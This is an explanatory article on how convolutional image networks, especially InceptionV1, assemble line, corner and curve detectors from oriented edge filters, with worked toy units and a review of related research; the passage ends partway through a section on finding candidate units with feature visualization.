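# How convolutional vision networks build line, corner and curve detectors from oriented edge filters, and how to identify them

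## What line, corner and curve detectors are

Line, corner and curve detectors are units in an image-recognition network that respond most strongly to one simple shape: a long straight contour, two edges meeting at an angle, or an arc. Convolutional networks learn these detectors during training. The first layer learns small filters for oriented edges, called Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade away from the center. The next few layers combine these filters into units for lines, corners and curves, and later layers combine those into detectors for circles, wheels and animal heads.

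Each detector responds best at one orientation. A straight line looks the same after a half turn, so a set of line detectors only needs to cover 180 degrees. Curve and corner detectors need to cover the full 360 degrees because curves and corners look different after a half turn. For example, an arc that bulges upward becomes one that bulges downward.

### How a convolutional layer works

A digital image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes a stack of grids and computes a new stack from it. Each grid in the new stack belongs to one unit (many authors write "neuron", "channel" or "feature map"). What sets one unit apart from another is its filter, a small block of weights, together with one extra constant, the bias. To get the unit's value at one position, the network lays the filter over the input there, multiplies every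 input number by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and adds the bias:

z(p) = b + Σ_i Σ_d w_i(d) · a_i(p + d)

Here p is the position, i runs over the input grids, d runs over the cells of the filter, and a_i(p + d) is the value of input grid i at offset d from p. The sum z is the unit's pre-activation. The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative sums with zero. The result, max(0, z), is the unit's activation.

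For example, a 3×3 filter might have weights of +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right, with a bias of −1. On a patch that is bright (1) on the left and dark (0) on the right, the pre-activation is 3 − 1 = 2 and the unit fires. On an evenly bright patch, the two columns cancel and the pre-activation is −1. On a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, it is −4. The last two patches both give an activation of zero, although the unit was much closer to firing on the evenly bright one. People who study single units often plot pre-activations because they preserve this difference.

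Each unit is a single function that applies the same filter at every position in the image. Which unit fires indicates what is there, and the grid position where it fires indicates where. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a layer as this convolution and ReLU, followed in some layers by max pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Pooling and stacking layers both widen the receptive field, which is the patch of the original image that can affect a unit's value at one position.

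Training sets the weights automatically. It runs labelled images through the network, compares the output with the correct labels, and slightly adjusts every weight and bias in the direction that reduces the error.

### InceptionV1 and its first five layers

The best-studied curve detectors are in InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) and entered in that year's ImageNet competition as GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with weights and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, with about 1.3 million in its 2012 training set. The labels name objects, not lines, corners or curves.

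Five layers are relevant to the discussion below. The table gives their receptive fields, calculated from the filter and step sizes that Szegedy and colleagues report.

| Layer | Filters | Units | Grid of positions | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7, in steps of 2 pixels | 64 | 112×112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 |
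| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling, in parallel | 256 | 28×28 | 27 to 59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling, in parallel | 480 | 28×28 | 59 to 91 |

That makes 1,056 units, roughly a tenth of the network. The two "mixed" layers are Inception modules, which gave the network its name. Each module applies filters of several sizes to the same input and stacks the results. For example, mixed3b has 128 units with 1×1 filters, 192 with 3×3 filters, 96 with 5×5 filters and 64 that read from a pooling step. Large filters take a lot of computation when the input has many grids, so a 1×1 convolution first reduces the number of grids (to 32 before the 5×5 filters in mixed3b).

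The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels. A full circle of that size is about 120 pixels across, which is wider than the largest receptive field in the layer, so each unit receives input from only part of the circle.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a visual system assembles shapes from oriented edges long predates deep learning and comes from recordings in cats. In 1958, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel spent about a month showing small light and dark spots to anaesthetized cats, but cells in the visual cortex hardly responded. Hubel (1981) recounts in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that a cell suddenly began to fire as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot into the apparatus. The edge of the glass had accidentally cast a faint straight shadow on the retina, and the cell was responding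 to that shadow rather than to the dot. It fired only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations.

Hubel and Wiesel sorted such cells into types. A simple cell has excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side in its receptive field, so a line must lie in exactly the right place to excite it. A complex cell responds to a line of the right orientation anywhere in its field. Hubel explains this by supposing that it takes input from many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. A third group responds to a short line and responds less as the line gets longer, a property called end-stopping. These cells matter most for shape because they are quiet along a straight contour and active where it stops, so they can mark ends, corners and bends.

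In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) classed 25 of 272 macaque cells as simple, 177 as complex and 53 as end-stopped, which they called "hypercomplex". These proportions are rough because simple cells are small and hard to isolate, and because Hubel and Wiesel had not thought to vary the length of the line in their early experiments. They proposed that simple cells feed complex cells, which in turn feed hypercomplex cells, but called this scheme "possibly over-simplified". By 1981 another physiologist had shown that it was by finding end-stopped cells that were otherwise simple, and Hubel preferred to treat end-stopping as a property that both simple and complex cells can have.

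Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the hierarchy of simple and complex cells into a computer model. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network in which layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, alternate with layers of "C-cells", modelled on complex cells. The S-cells are grouped into planes, and all the cells in a plane apply the same input weights at different positions, as in a modern convolutional layer. Fukushima sketches how such a network might recognise a letter A. One plane responds to the pointed top, other planes respond to the places where the crossbar meets the legs, and a cell in the next stage fires only when these parts are in the right arrangement with no stray line ends among them. This example illustrates what could form. In the simulation, Fukushima trained the network on the digits 0 to 4 and mainly checked whether the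 last layer told them apart.

In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) counted the units that preferred corners in a model with two layers and no convolution. The model learned from unlabeled 14-by-14-pixel patches of natural images, under a penalty that kept each unit inactive most of the time. The first layer learned Gabor-like edges. In the second, some units joined edges lying end to end into longer contours, and others joined edges at an angle. The researchers tested the second layer with the angled lines that earlier studies had used to test macaque neurons in V2, the area just after the primary visual cortex. In the model, 17% of units responded best to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the macaque neurons. Without the penalty, the model's share fell to 2%. Lee and colleagues did not claim that the cortex works like their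 model, but they suggested that contours, corners and junctions may be basic to the statistics of natural images, which would explain why quite different learning systems develop detectors for them.

Six years later, Zeiler and Fergus found corners in a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. They projected the strongest activations of each layer back into pixels and saw corners and other combinations of edges and colours in the second layer, textures in the third, and dog faces and whole objects in higher layers. They showed the nine strongest activations for a random selection of units, which is good evidence of what excites a unit most but reveals very little about the weaker responses that make up most of its activity.

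*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles that went through InceptionV1 unit by unit and ran in the online journal Distill until 2021. The researchers studied ten curve detectors in mixed3b most closely, which took months instead of the week they had expected.

### Why curves became the test case

So much effort for ten units makes sense only because researchers disagree about whether units beyond the first layer of a vision network stand for anything a person could name. Almost everyone accepts that the first layer contains edge filters. Olah and colleagues describe sceptics who argue that networks rely mostly on texture, local structure or patterns that people cannot perceive, and that the supposed ear and car detectors are either unimportant or misread. Those examples make the dispute hard to settle, because few people can say exactly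 how a dog detector differs from a detector for some texture that dogs usually have.

Detecting curves is a modest but real step up from detecting edges, and tracing curves in natural photographs is a hard problem for hand-written computer vision too. Curve detectors are also convenient to study because arcs of known radius and orientation are easy to draw, unlike a dog's ear, and there are few enough layers between mixed3b and the pixels to follow every connection back to the input.

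A sceptic can accept that a network has curve detectors and still doubt that it has dog-head detectors, since an arc is a fairly local pattern. Curve detectors can settle the narrower question of whether training on object labels ever produces a unit beyond the first layer whose behaviour fits a short description.

Later researchers have used curve detectors to test new methods. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls these units probably the best characterised in the network and applies sparse autoencoders to them, which rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses them as a known answer for checking a related technique, and concludes that the separate units are fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors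 outside convolutional networks, in the second layer of a vision transformer.

### What it means to call a unit a curve detector

People who disagree about whether a unit detects curves often have different claims in mind. The weakest claim is that whenever the unit fires strongly, its receptive field contains a curve. This is easy to check but leaves many questions about the unit unanswered. The Circuits researchers set out to defend four stronger claims.

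The first is causality, meaning that the curve itself, rather than something that tends to accompany curves, makes the unit fire. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of the ten units show clocks, so a clock detector would pass the weak test almost as well.

Generality means the unit responds to curves over a wide range of radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. A unit that fired only for thin black arcs on white paper would satisfy causality but not generality.

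A unit is pure if it detects only one kind of feature. Some units are not pure, such as one deeper in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. The curve detectors also respond weakly to straight edges and angles, but the researchers do not count this against purity, because a straight edge is an arc of infinite radius and an angle is a crude curve. That seems reasonable, but the claim of purity rules out less with each weak response excused as a near-curve, so it has to come with an account of how the response should fall off as a shape gets less curved.

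The last claim, family, is that the units together cover every orientation. Studying a single unit can't establish this.

Olah and colleagues don't count units that respond to straight lines or sharp corners as curve detectors. They also exclude the many units that use curves to respond to something more specific, such as a circle, a spiral or an S-shape.

In support of their account they offer seven kinds of evidence, all of which would serve for other features as well:

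1. Feature visualization: optimize an image to make the unit fire as strongly as possible, and see whether a curve appears.
2. Dataset examples: collect the ImageNet photographs that excite the unit strongly or moderately, and check them for curves in the expected orientation.
3. Synthetic examples: draw curves with chosen orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and record the response to each.
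4. Joint tuning: rotate a photograph that excites one unit, and watch whether the next unit in the family takes over as the first falls silent.
5. Feature implementation: read the weights that feed the unit, and see whether they amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. Feature use: look at which later units draw on it, and whether those are units for circles, spirals and other things that contain curves.
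7. Handwritten circuits: set all the weights by hand according to the explanation, and compare the result with the original units.

The second, third and fourth are old methods of visual neuroscience. The last three require access to every weight in the network, which physiologists recording from a cortex do not have. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that even all seven together cannot rule out some rare stimulus, unrelated to curves, that also makes a unit fire. The evidence can only show that such a stimulus is uncommon or has a weak effect. The list can also serve as an order of work for studying an unfamiliar network. Visualizations and dataset examples take seconds per unit and identify candidates, which drawn and rotated stimuli then measure. Reading, cutting and rebuilding the weights is slow, so it is worth starting only on units that have passed the earlier tests.

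## From oriented edges to lines, corners and curves

Once a layer contains units for edges at a few orientations, a handful of weights and a bias are enough to build a corner or arc detector from them. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. Hand-built detectors also make it easier to see what each part of the learned circuit contributes.

### The Gabor filter

Most first-layer units in trained image networks are either Gabor filters or color-contrast filters, which respond to one color on one side and a roughly opposite color on the other. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that oriented edge and blob filters often appear in the first layer whatever task the network is learning.

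A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped window:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−u²/2σ_u² − v²/2σ_v²) · cos(2πv/λ + φ)

u = x cos θ + y sin θ
v = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Here x and y are distances from the filter's center, with y pointing up. The second and third lines rotate the coordinates, so that u runs along the stripes and v runs across them. The formula has six parameters:

- θ is the orientation of the stripes. At 0° they are horizontal, at 45° they rise to the right, at 90° they are vertical, and at 135° they fall to the right.
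- λ is the wavelength, the distance from one positive stripe to the next.
- φ is the phase, which slides the stripes sideways under the window. At 0° a positive stripe sits in the middle and the filter responds best to a thin bright line. At 90° or −90° the border between a positive and a negative stripe sits in the middle, and the filter responds best to an edge.
- σ_u and σ_v are the length and width of the window. A longer window narrows the range of orientations that excite the filter.
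- A is the overall strength. Flipping its sign has the same effect as adding 180° to the phase.

A filter in conv2d0 has 147 weights (7×7 pixels in three colors), and nothing in the architecture forces them into stripes. Training does that.

InceptionV1's first layer contains the usual two kinds of filter, but they are messier than those of other networks, probably because the error signal used in training reached the early layers in poor condition. InceptionV1 predates batch normalization, which rescales activations during training and makes deep networks much easier to train. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows the first layer of a later version of the network that uses batch normalization. Its filters are visibly cleaner, which fits this explanation, though the paper calls it only likely.

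### Why one filter misses some edges

A single Gabor filter responds to an edge only when the edge lies in the right place under its stripes. A toy version with one row of six weights shows the problem:

odd filter: +1, −1, −2, +2, +1, −1

In an odd filter, the right half mirrors the left half with the sign reversed, as in a Gabor filter with a phase of 90° or −90°. Suppose the image is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. With no bias, the pre-activation is then the sum of the weights on the bright side. This sum is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 when the edge is exactly in the middle, 0 when it is one pixel to the left or right, and −1 when it is two pixels away. After the ReLU, the filter responds at only one of these five positions.

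Sliding the filter across the image doesn't solve this, because the filters in conv2d0 move in steps of 2 pixels. An edge one pixel to the right of one filter position is one pixel to the left of the next, and the toy filter gives zero at both.

Simple cells in the visual cortex have similar gaps. In *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells*, a study of cats, most simple cells had "null" phases, positions of a striped pattern that left the cell's firing unchanged.

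Other filters can fill the gaps. One is the same filter with every sign reversed, which responds where the original had a negative pre-activation. Another is an "even" filter, whose two halves mirror each other without a change of sign:

even filter: 0, −2, +2, +2, −2, 0

The table lists the activations of both filters and their negatives for the dark-to-bright edge.

| Edge position (pixels from the center) | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
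|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd filter | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd filter, signs reversed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Even filter | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even filter, signs reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of all four | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The sum responds at every position. It also stays the same if the bright and dark sides swap, because each filter then gives the response its reversed partner gave before.

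### Complex Gabor units

A complex Gabor unit is a positively weighted sum of the outputs of several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including pairs of filters that are negatives of each other. InceptionV1 builds these units in conv2d1, where the 1×1 filters give each unit exactly one weight for each of the 64 units in conv2d0.

In InceptionV1 and other vision models, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs of opposite sign, because the ReLU discards the negative half of a filter's output. The second filter recovers that half, since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|.

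Max pooling between conv2d0 and conv2d1 also lets an edge shift slightly within a pooling neighborhood without changing the result. But pooling can't make an edge detector respond equally whichever side is dark, and it can't recover an edge that the filter didn't detect anywhere in the neighborhood.

The classical counterpart in vision science is the energy model of complex cells. It takes one odd and one even filter with the same orientation and wavelength, squares both outputs and adds them:

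E = (odd output)² + (even output)²

For the toy filters this gives 1, 4, 4, 4, 1 across the five edge positions, and the square root is 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, the same as the sum in the table. The match is less exact for a drifting pattern of regular stripes. The two outputs then rise and fall like a sine and a cosine, so their squares always add up to the same total, but the sum of their absolute values varies by up to 41%. A network can smooth out this variation by pooling filters with more than two phases.

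Hubel explained complex cells as pooling over position instead of phase. Rodríguez-Sánchez and Tsotsos (2011), in *The importance of intermediate representations for the modeling of 2D shape detection*, built a model cell that way, as a weighted sum of five simple cells, each shifted sideways and with its negative responses set to zero. They tried both Gabor filters and differences of two Gaussians for the simple cells, and the differences of Gaussians gave better results. The exact formula for the first stage therefore matters less than it might seem, as long as the filter has an orientation and a few alternating stripes.

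Besides complex Gabors, conv2d1 has units that respond to color contrast with more tolerance than the first layer does, to edges over a wider range of orientations, or to coarser patterns.

### Line and corner units

conv2d2 is the first layer that can combine edges from different places. Its filters cover 3×3 positions, and neighboring positions are 4 pixels apart in the original image. In the examples that follow, each input is a complex Gabor unit that gives 1 when an edge of its orientation lies at its position and 0 when there is no edge there.

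A unit can detect a horizontal line with only three weights, each +1, for horizontal edges at the left, center and right, and a bias of −2. A line through all three positions gives 3 − 2 = 1. A short horizontal edge at one position gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

A corner needs two orientations. Consider a unit for the shape of the letter L, with one arm going up and the other going right. Write V for the vertical-edge unit and H for the horizontal-edge unit:

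z = V(above) + H(right) − V(below) − H(left) − 1

The two positive weights are for the arms of the L, and the two negative weights are for the same edges continued past the corner. The L gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the unit fires.

A vertical line activates V both above and below. The two contributions cancel, leaving only the bias of −1, so the unit stays inactive. A horizontal line also gives −1. A T-junction that contains the L has one extra arm, to the left or below, so it gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. A cross has both extra arms and gives −1. Rotating the L by 90°, 180° and 270° produces the other three corners, which give −1, −3 and −1. Rotating the weights by the same angles produces a unit that detects each of these corners.

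### An arch unit

A curve detector follows the same plan, but with edges whose orientation changes gradually. An arc that bulges upward rises on the left, runs level in the middle and falls on the right. The unit reads three neighboring positions in a row:

z = E45(left) + E0(center) + E135(right) − E135(left) − E45(right) − 1.5

E45 is the unit for edges at 45°, and so on. The two negative weights are for the edges of a cup, an arc that bulges downward.

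Real edge units are not perfectly selective, so this example assumes that an edge also drives units tuned 45° away, at a strength of 0.4, but not those tuned 90° away. The arch fully excites all three positive inputs and does not excite either negative input, giving 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

A straight horizontal line fully activates the center input. On each side, it activates both the 45° and the 135° units at 0.4, and these cancel because their weights have opposite signs. The total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the unit does not activate. For a cup, the center contributes +1 and each side contributes −1, so the total is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5.

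The spacing of the positions determines how large an arch the unit responds to. An arc that reaches a 45° tilt at a distance of 4 pixels from its highest point has a radius of about 5.7 pixels, and its two side pieces lie 1.7 pixels lower than the top. The unit still fires because complex Gabor units tolerate small shifts, so three positions in a straight row can detect a curved shape.

This means conv2d2 can detect only very small curves. The mixed3b curve detectors respond best to arcs with a radius of 60 pixels. Such an arc turns by less than 8° over the 8 pixels between the left and right inputs of the arch unit, so the unit would respond to it as it would to a straight line. Detecting large curves requires later layers, which combine edges and smaller curves over longer distances.

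### What inhibition adds

Both units have negative weights. To show what these do that the bias alone could not, the next table compares each unit with a copy that has the same positive weights and bias but no negative weights. It also shows what happens when the contrast doubles, so that every edge drives its units twice as strongly.

| Unit and shape | With inhibition | Without | With inhibition, double contrast | Without, double contrast |
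|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner unit: corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Corner unit: vertical line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corner unit: T-junction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Corner unit: cross | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Arch unit: arch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Arch unit: straight line | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Arch unit: cup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Without inhibition, the corner unit responds to a T-junction or a cross exactly as it does to a corner, because both arms excite it and additional edges don't reduce its response. The arch unit without inhibition responds weakly to a straight line, because a horizontal edge partly excites the 45° and 135° units.

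A more negative bias would fix the second problem, but only at one contrast. With a bias of −1.8 and no inhibition, the arch unit outputs 0 for the ordinary straight line, but 1.8 for a line of double the contrast, more than the 1.2 it outputs for an ordinary arch. The bias is fixed, while excitation and inhibition both grow with the contrast of the image, so inhibition can cancel unwanted excitation at any contrast.

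It doesn't remove the problem entirely. At double contrast the arch unit still gives 0.5 for a straight line, because nothing offsets the level edge at the center. At half contrast the bias cancels the unit's response to the arch itself (1.5 − 1.5 = 0), so the unit fails to detect it.

### What conv2d2 learned

Units of these types are recognizable in conv2d2. About 25% of its 192 units are line detectors, which respond more to a single long line than to the striped pattern of a Gabor filter. Other units detect tiny curves, corners, or lines that spread out from a point, and one unit detects a very small circle. Many of the remaining units respond to textures and colors. Researchers of the Circuits thread sorted the units by eye, studying some at length and others for only a few minutes. The 25% is a rough figure, since they also regarded some of their categories as little more than conveniences.

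Olah and colleagues show that the circle unit and the diverging-lines unit both take input from line-like complex Gabor units at positions around a center. The circle unit has positive weights for edges perpendicular to the line from the center to each position, while the diverging-lines unit has positive weights for edges parallel to that line. In the upper right corner of the filter, for example, an edge at 135° excites the circle unit and an edge at 45° excites the diverging-lines unit.

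The two hand-built units are pieces of these larger patterns. The arch unit's positive weights match the top row of the circle pattern, and its negative weights match the sides of the diverging pattern's top row. The corner unit's positive weights are two spokes of the diverging pattern.

Unlike the hand-built line detector, the learned ones also receive input from color-contrast units. A horizontal line detector responds more strongly when the colors above and below the line differ, whatever those colors are, and a color change from left to right inhibits it. This makes sense if the detectors' purpose is to find the borders of objects, because the two sides of a border often differ in color.

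The learned units also differ from the idealized ones in firing moderately at incomplete versions of their shapes, as the arch unit would at an arch with one side missing (2 − 1.5 = 0.5).

mixed3a repeats the process with lines and curves as its raw material. Triangle detectors form from line detectors, including some whose line lies away from the center of the receptive field. Small circle and eye detectors form from the tiny curves and circles of conv2d2. Olah and colleagues found that the weight pattern that turns small curves into a small circle appears again in later layers, where it turns large curves into a large circle.

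Naming a unit after the shape it responds to best can give the wrong idea of how the network uses it. Later layers often use the triangle detectors, for example, simply to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to find the borders of convex shapes.

### Curvature from end-stopped cells

Vision scientists worked out ways to compute curvature from oriented filters long before anyone could read the weights of a trained network. In 1987 Dobbins, Zucker and Cynader proposed that end-stopped cells, which respond less as a line gets longer, compute curvature. *On the Computational Neurobiology of Curve Detection* (Zucker, Dobbins and Iverson, 1990) summarizes the idea as taking non-linear differences between orientation measurements at different scales. A short filter and a long filter respond alike to a straight line, but a curve bends away from the long filter, so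 the two responses differ.

Rodríguez-Sánchez and Tsotsos used a version with one cell in the center and two displaced along its preferred orientation:

R = Φ[c · ReLU(R_center) − c₁ · ReLU(R_1) − c₂ · ReLU(R_2)]

The c's are adjustable strengths, and Φ cuts off negative values and flattens very large ones. The center cell is a simple cell. The two displaced cells are complex cells that are wider than the center cell and inhibit the response.

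In the same simplified terms as the arch unit, this cell receives input from a horizontal edge unit at each of the three positions, with a weight of +1 in the center and −0.5 at each side. A straight line gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An arch gives 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, because its sides tilt by 45° and activate the horizontal units there to only 0.4. A cup also gives 0.6, so the cell's output shows that a contour bends but not which way.

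Changing the orientation of the two inhibitory cells makes the end-stopped cell sensitive to the direction of a curve. If the left one responds to 135° and the right one to 45°, each with a weight of −1, an arch gives 1 and a cup gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0. The arch unit has the same negative weights, but it also has positive weights at the sides. End-stopping detects the absence of a straight continuation, so a short horizontal bar with nothing on either side also gives 1, the same as an arch. The arch unit outputs 0 for this bar because it requires some sign of a curved continuation.

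The size of the cells determines the curvature they respond to best. In one set of experiments by Rodríguez-Sánchez and Tsotsos, 40-pixel center cells gave at least 90% of their maximum response to radii of 6 to 11 pixels, 60-pixel cells to radii of 25 to 52, 88-pixel cells to radii of 48 to 77, and 120-pixel cells to radii of 140 to over 300. Combining the four sizes with two directions gave eight classes of curvature.

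They compared the model's output with published recordings from V4, a later area of the macaque visual cortex, for 49 shapes. The average error was 0.074 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). They concluded that the middle stages of a vision system may not need learning, because the relevant cells are understood well enough to specify by hand. The fit is good evidence that end-stopping can produce such responses, but weaker evidence that the cortex produces them this way, since another method of computing curvature might fit equally well.

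A later study, *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey*, mapped patches of cortex that respond to curved patterns and compared them with maps of end-stopping. The two kinds of map overlapped by only about a third. The study describes end-stopping as essential to computing curvature but not sufficient for all of it.

### Arclets

The second design is closer to the arch unit. An "arclet" is a filter made of three Gabor filters placed along a circular arc, each rotated by the same angle from the one before. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* (Kellman, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a working model with arclets at six scales. Each scale has 13 turning angles (six in each direction, plus zero), which makes 78 types in total. An arclet with a turning angle of zero is a line detector, so lines and curves belong to one series.

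The three pieces must be "co-circular", meaning that a single circle is tangent to all of them. Two edge pieces are co-circular when the line joining them makes the same angle with both, on opposite sides. If the first piece has orientation θ and the joining line has orientation α, the second piece must have orientation 2α − θ. In the arch unit, the center piece is at 0° and the right piece slopes down at 45°, so the line joining them must slope down at 22.5°. It therefore drops 1.7 pixels over 4 pixels horizontally, the same figure as before.

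The model takes filled shapes on a plain background and measures how strongly each arclet responds along the outline, relative to its maximum possible response. Arclets with different scales and angles then compete for each stretch of the outline, and the model represents the outline as a chain of segments, each with constant curvature. Kellman and colleagues report that these representations agree well with human perception, even for shapes whose outlines have no part with constant curvature.

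Arclets differ from InceptionV1 in two ways. They use odd Gabor filters directly, so their responses depend on which side of the contour is dark. That works for filled shapes on a plain background, but complex Gabor units handle photographs better because the brighter side can change along a single outline. Arclets also rely on competition to suppress incorrect responses, whereas the arch unit uses negative weights.

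In the computer vision system of Zucker and colleagues, two neighboring edge estimates strengthen each other if they are co-circular for a given curvature and weaken each other if they are not. The system repeats this step two or three times to clean up the estimates. A convolutional layer with positive weights for compatible edges and negative weights for incompatible ones does something similar in a single pass.

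### Which filter shapes trained networks converge to

The evidence so far suggests that training produces broadly similar filters in different networks, although most of this evidence concerns the filters' spatial shape and not the features that units detect.

*CNN Filter DB* (2022) collected over 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from hundreds of trained networks and found them fairly similar across tasks, datasets and architectures. The most specialized filters were in the last layers.

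More recent work has focused on depthwise-separable networks, which split a convolutional layer into two steps. An ordinary layer learns a separate spatial filter for every pair of input and output units. A depthwise-separable layer applies one spatial filter to each input grid, then mixes the results with 1×1 weights. For 96 inputs, 96 outputs and 7×7 filters, this cuts the number of weights from 451,584 to 13,920. It also makes the spatial filters much easier to compare.

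Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that the spatial filters in depthwise-separable networks stay generic in every layer, contrary to the common expectation that deep filters become specific to particular classes. This seems to conflict with the 2022 result about the last layers. One possible explanation is that the 1×1 weights do the specialized computation, so the spatial filters can stay simple.

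Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, then reduced the filters to a set of eight. They trained a small network to compress each 7×7 filter to a single number, and generated 50 candidate filters from evenly spaced values of that number. They replaced every filter in a trained network, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, with the closest candidate, allowing each candidate to be rescaled and shifted by a constant. Then they repeatedly removed the candidate that mattered least. Accuracy held up until about eight were left, and they chose the final set through a second search around the best candidates.

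Four of the eight filters compute differences between neighboring positions, one each for up, down, left and right. Two are broader edge filters, one horizontal and one vertical, that closely resemble the first derivative of a Gaussian. One has a positive center and a slightly negative surround, and the last is a small blur.

In the largest model tested, replacing 49,632 learned filters with versions of these eight, without further training, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8%. Using eight random filters instead lowered it to about 0.1%. So the choice of filters matters when swapping them into a trained network, but this test doesn't measure how much it matters when the rest of the network can adapt to the filters during training.

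In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the eight filters with idealized mathematical versions and trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with these versions frozen. It averaged 82.5% accuracy over three runs, compared with 82.8% for the ordinary network. Of the network's 6,624 filters, 4,176 were closest to the blur, and fewer than a quarter were closest to one of the six edge-like filters.

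None of the eight is a slanted edge filter, which raises the question of where slanted edges come from. Lindeberg and colleagues point to a standard identity. The rate of change in any direction φ is a mixture of the horizontal and vertical rates:

∂_φ = cos φ · ∂_x + sin φ · ∂_y

A network with only horizontal and vertical edge filters can therefore respond to an edge at any angle by mixing the two. However, each spatial filter in these networks reads a different input grid, so the identity describes what the filters could achieve together, not how any single unit works.

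The same approach runs into trouble with thin lines. Detecting a line takes second derivatives, and for a slanted line the formula includes a mixed term, ∂_xy:

∂_φφ = cos² φ · ∂_xx + 2 cos φ sin φ · ∂_xy + sin² φ · ∂_yy

Combining the small differences yields ∂_xx and ∂_yy, but none of the eight filters supplies ∂_xy. Without it, the formula at 45° reduces to (∂_xx + ∂_yy)/2, which responds equally to lines at every orientation. Lindeberg and colleagues suggest testing a ninth filter for the missing term. A network might also compute ∂_xy over two layers by taking a vertical difference of a horizontal difference.

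The hand-built units suggest why such plain filters could be useful beyond the first layer. The corner unit takes a vertical difference of the vertical edges (+1 above, −1 below) and a horizontal difference of the horizontal edges. The arch unit takes a horizontal difference of the 45° edges, takes another with the opposite sign of the 135° edges, and adds the horizontal edges at the center unchanged. Both units use simple spatial filters, and the shape they detect depends on which edges each filter is applied to. A depthwise-separable network could build either unit from filters much like the eight, using its 1×1 weights to combine the results. The shapes of ConvNeXt's spatial filters alone can't show whether it builds its corner and curve detectors this way.

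## Finding candidate units in a trained network

Finding the curve detectors in the first five layers of InceptionV1 means picking out about ten of 1,056 units. The usual procedure is to choose a layer, make a separate image to excite each unit, look at photographs that excite it to different degrees, and group the units that seem to detect the same shape.

### Choosing the layer

A unit can only detect an arc if the arc looks different from a straight line inside the unit's receptive field. Seen through a window c pixels wide, an arc of radius r departs from a straight line by at most

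s = r − √(r² − c²/4)

The table gives this bulge and the arc's turning angle for a radius of 60 pixels, where the mixed3b curve detectors respond most strongly.

| Layer | Widest receptive field (pixels) | Bulge (pixels) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | 0.1 | 7° |
| conv2d1 | 11 | 0.3 | 11° |
| conv2d2 | 19 | 0.8 | 18° |
| mixed3a | 59 | 7.8 | 59° |
| mixed3b | 91 | 20.9 | 99° |

In the receptive fields of units up to conv2d2, the arc stays within a pixel of a straight line, so a search for arcs of this size should start in mixed3a. Filter size can narrow the search further. Most of the curve detectors in mixed3b are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which has a fifth of the layer's units and the largest receptive fields.

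This calculation can rule layers out, but it can't show that a layer with a large enough receptive field contains any curve detectors. It also slightly overestimates the field's effective size, because pixels at the edge reach the unit through fewer connections than pixels in the middle.

### Making a feature visualization

To make a feature visualization, the computer starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the unit's value:

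x ← x + η · ∂z/∂x

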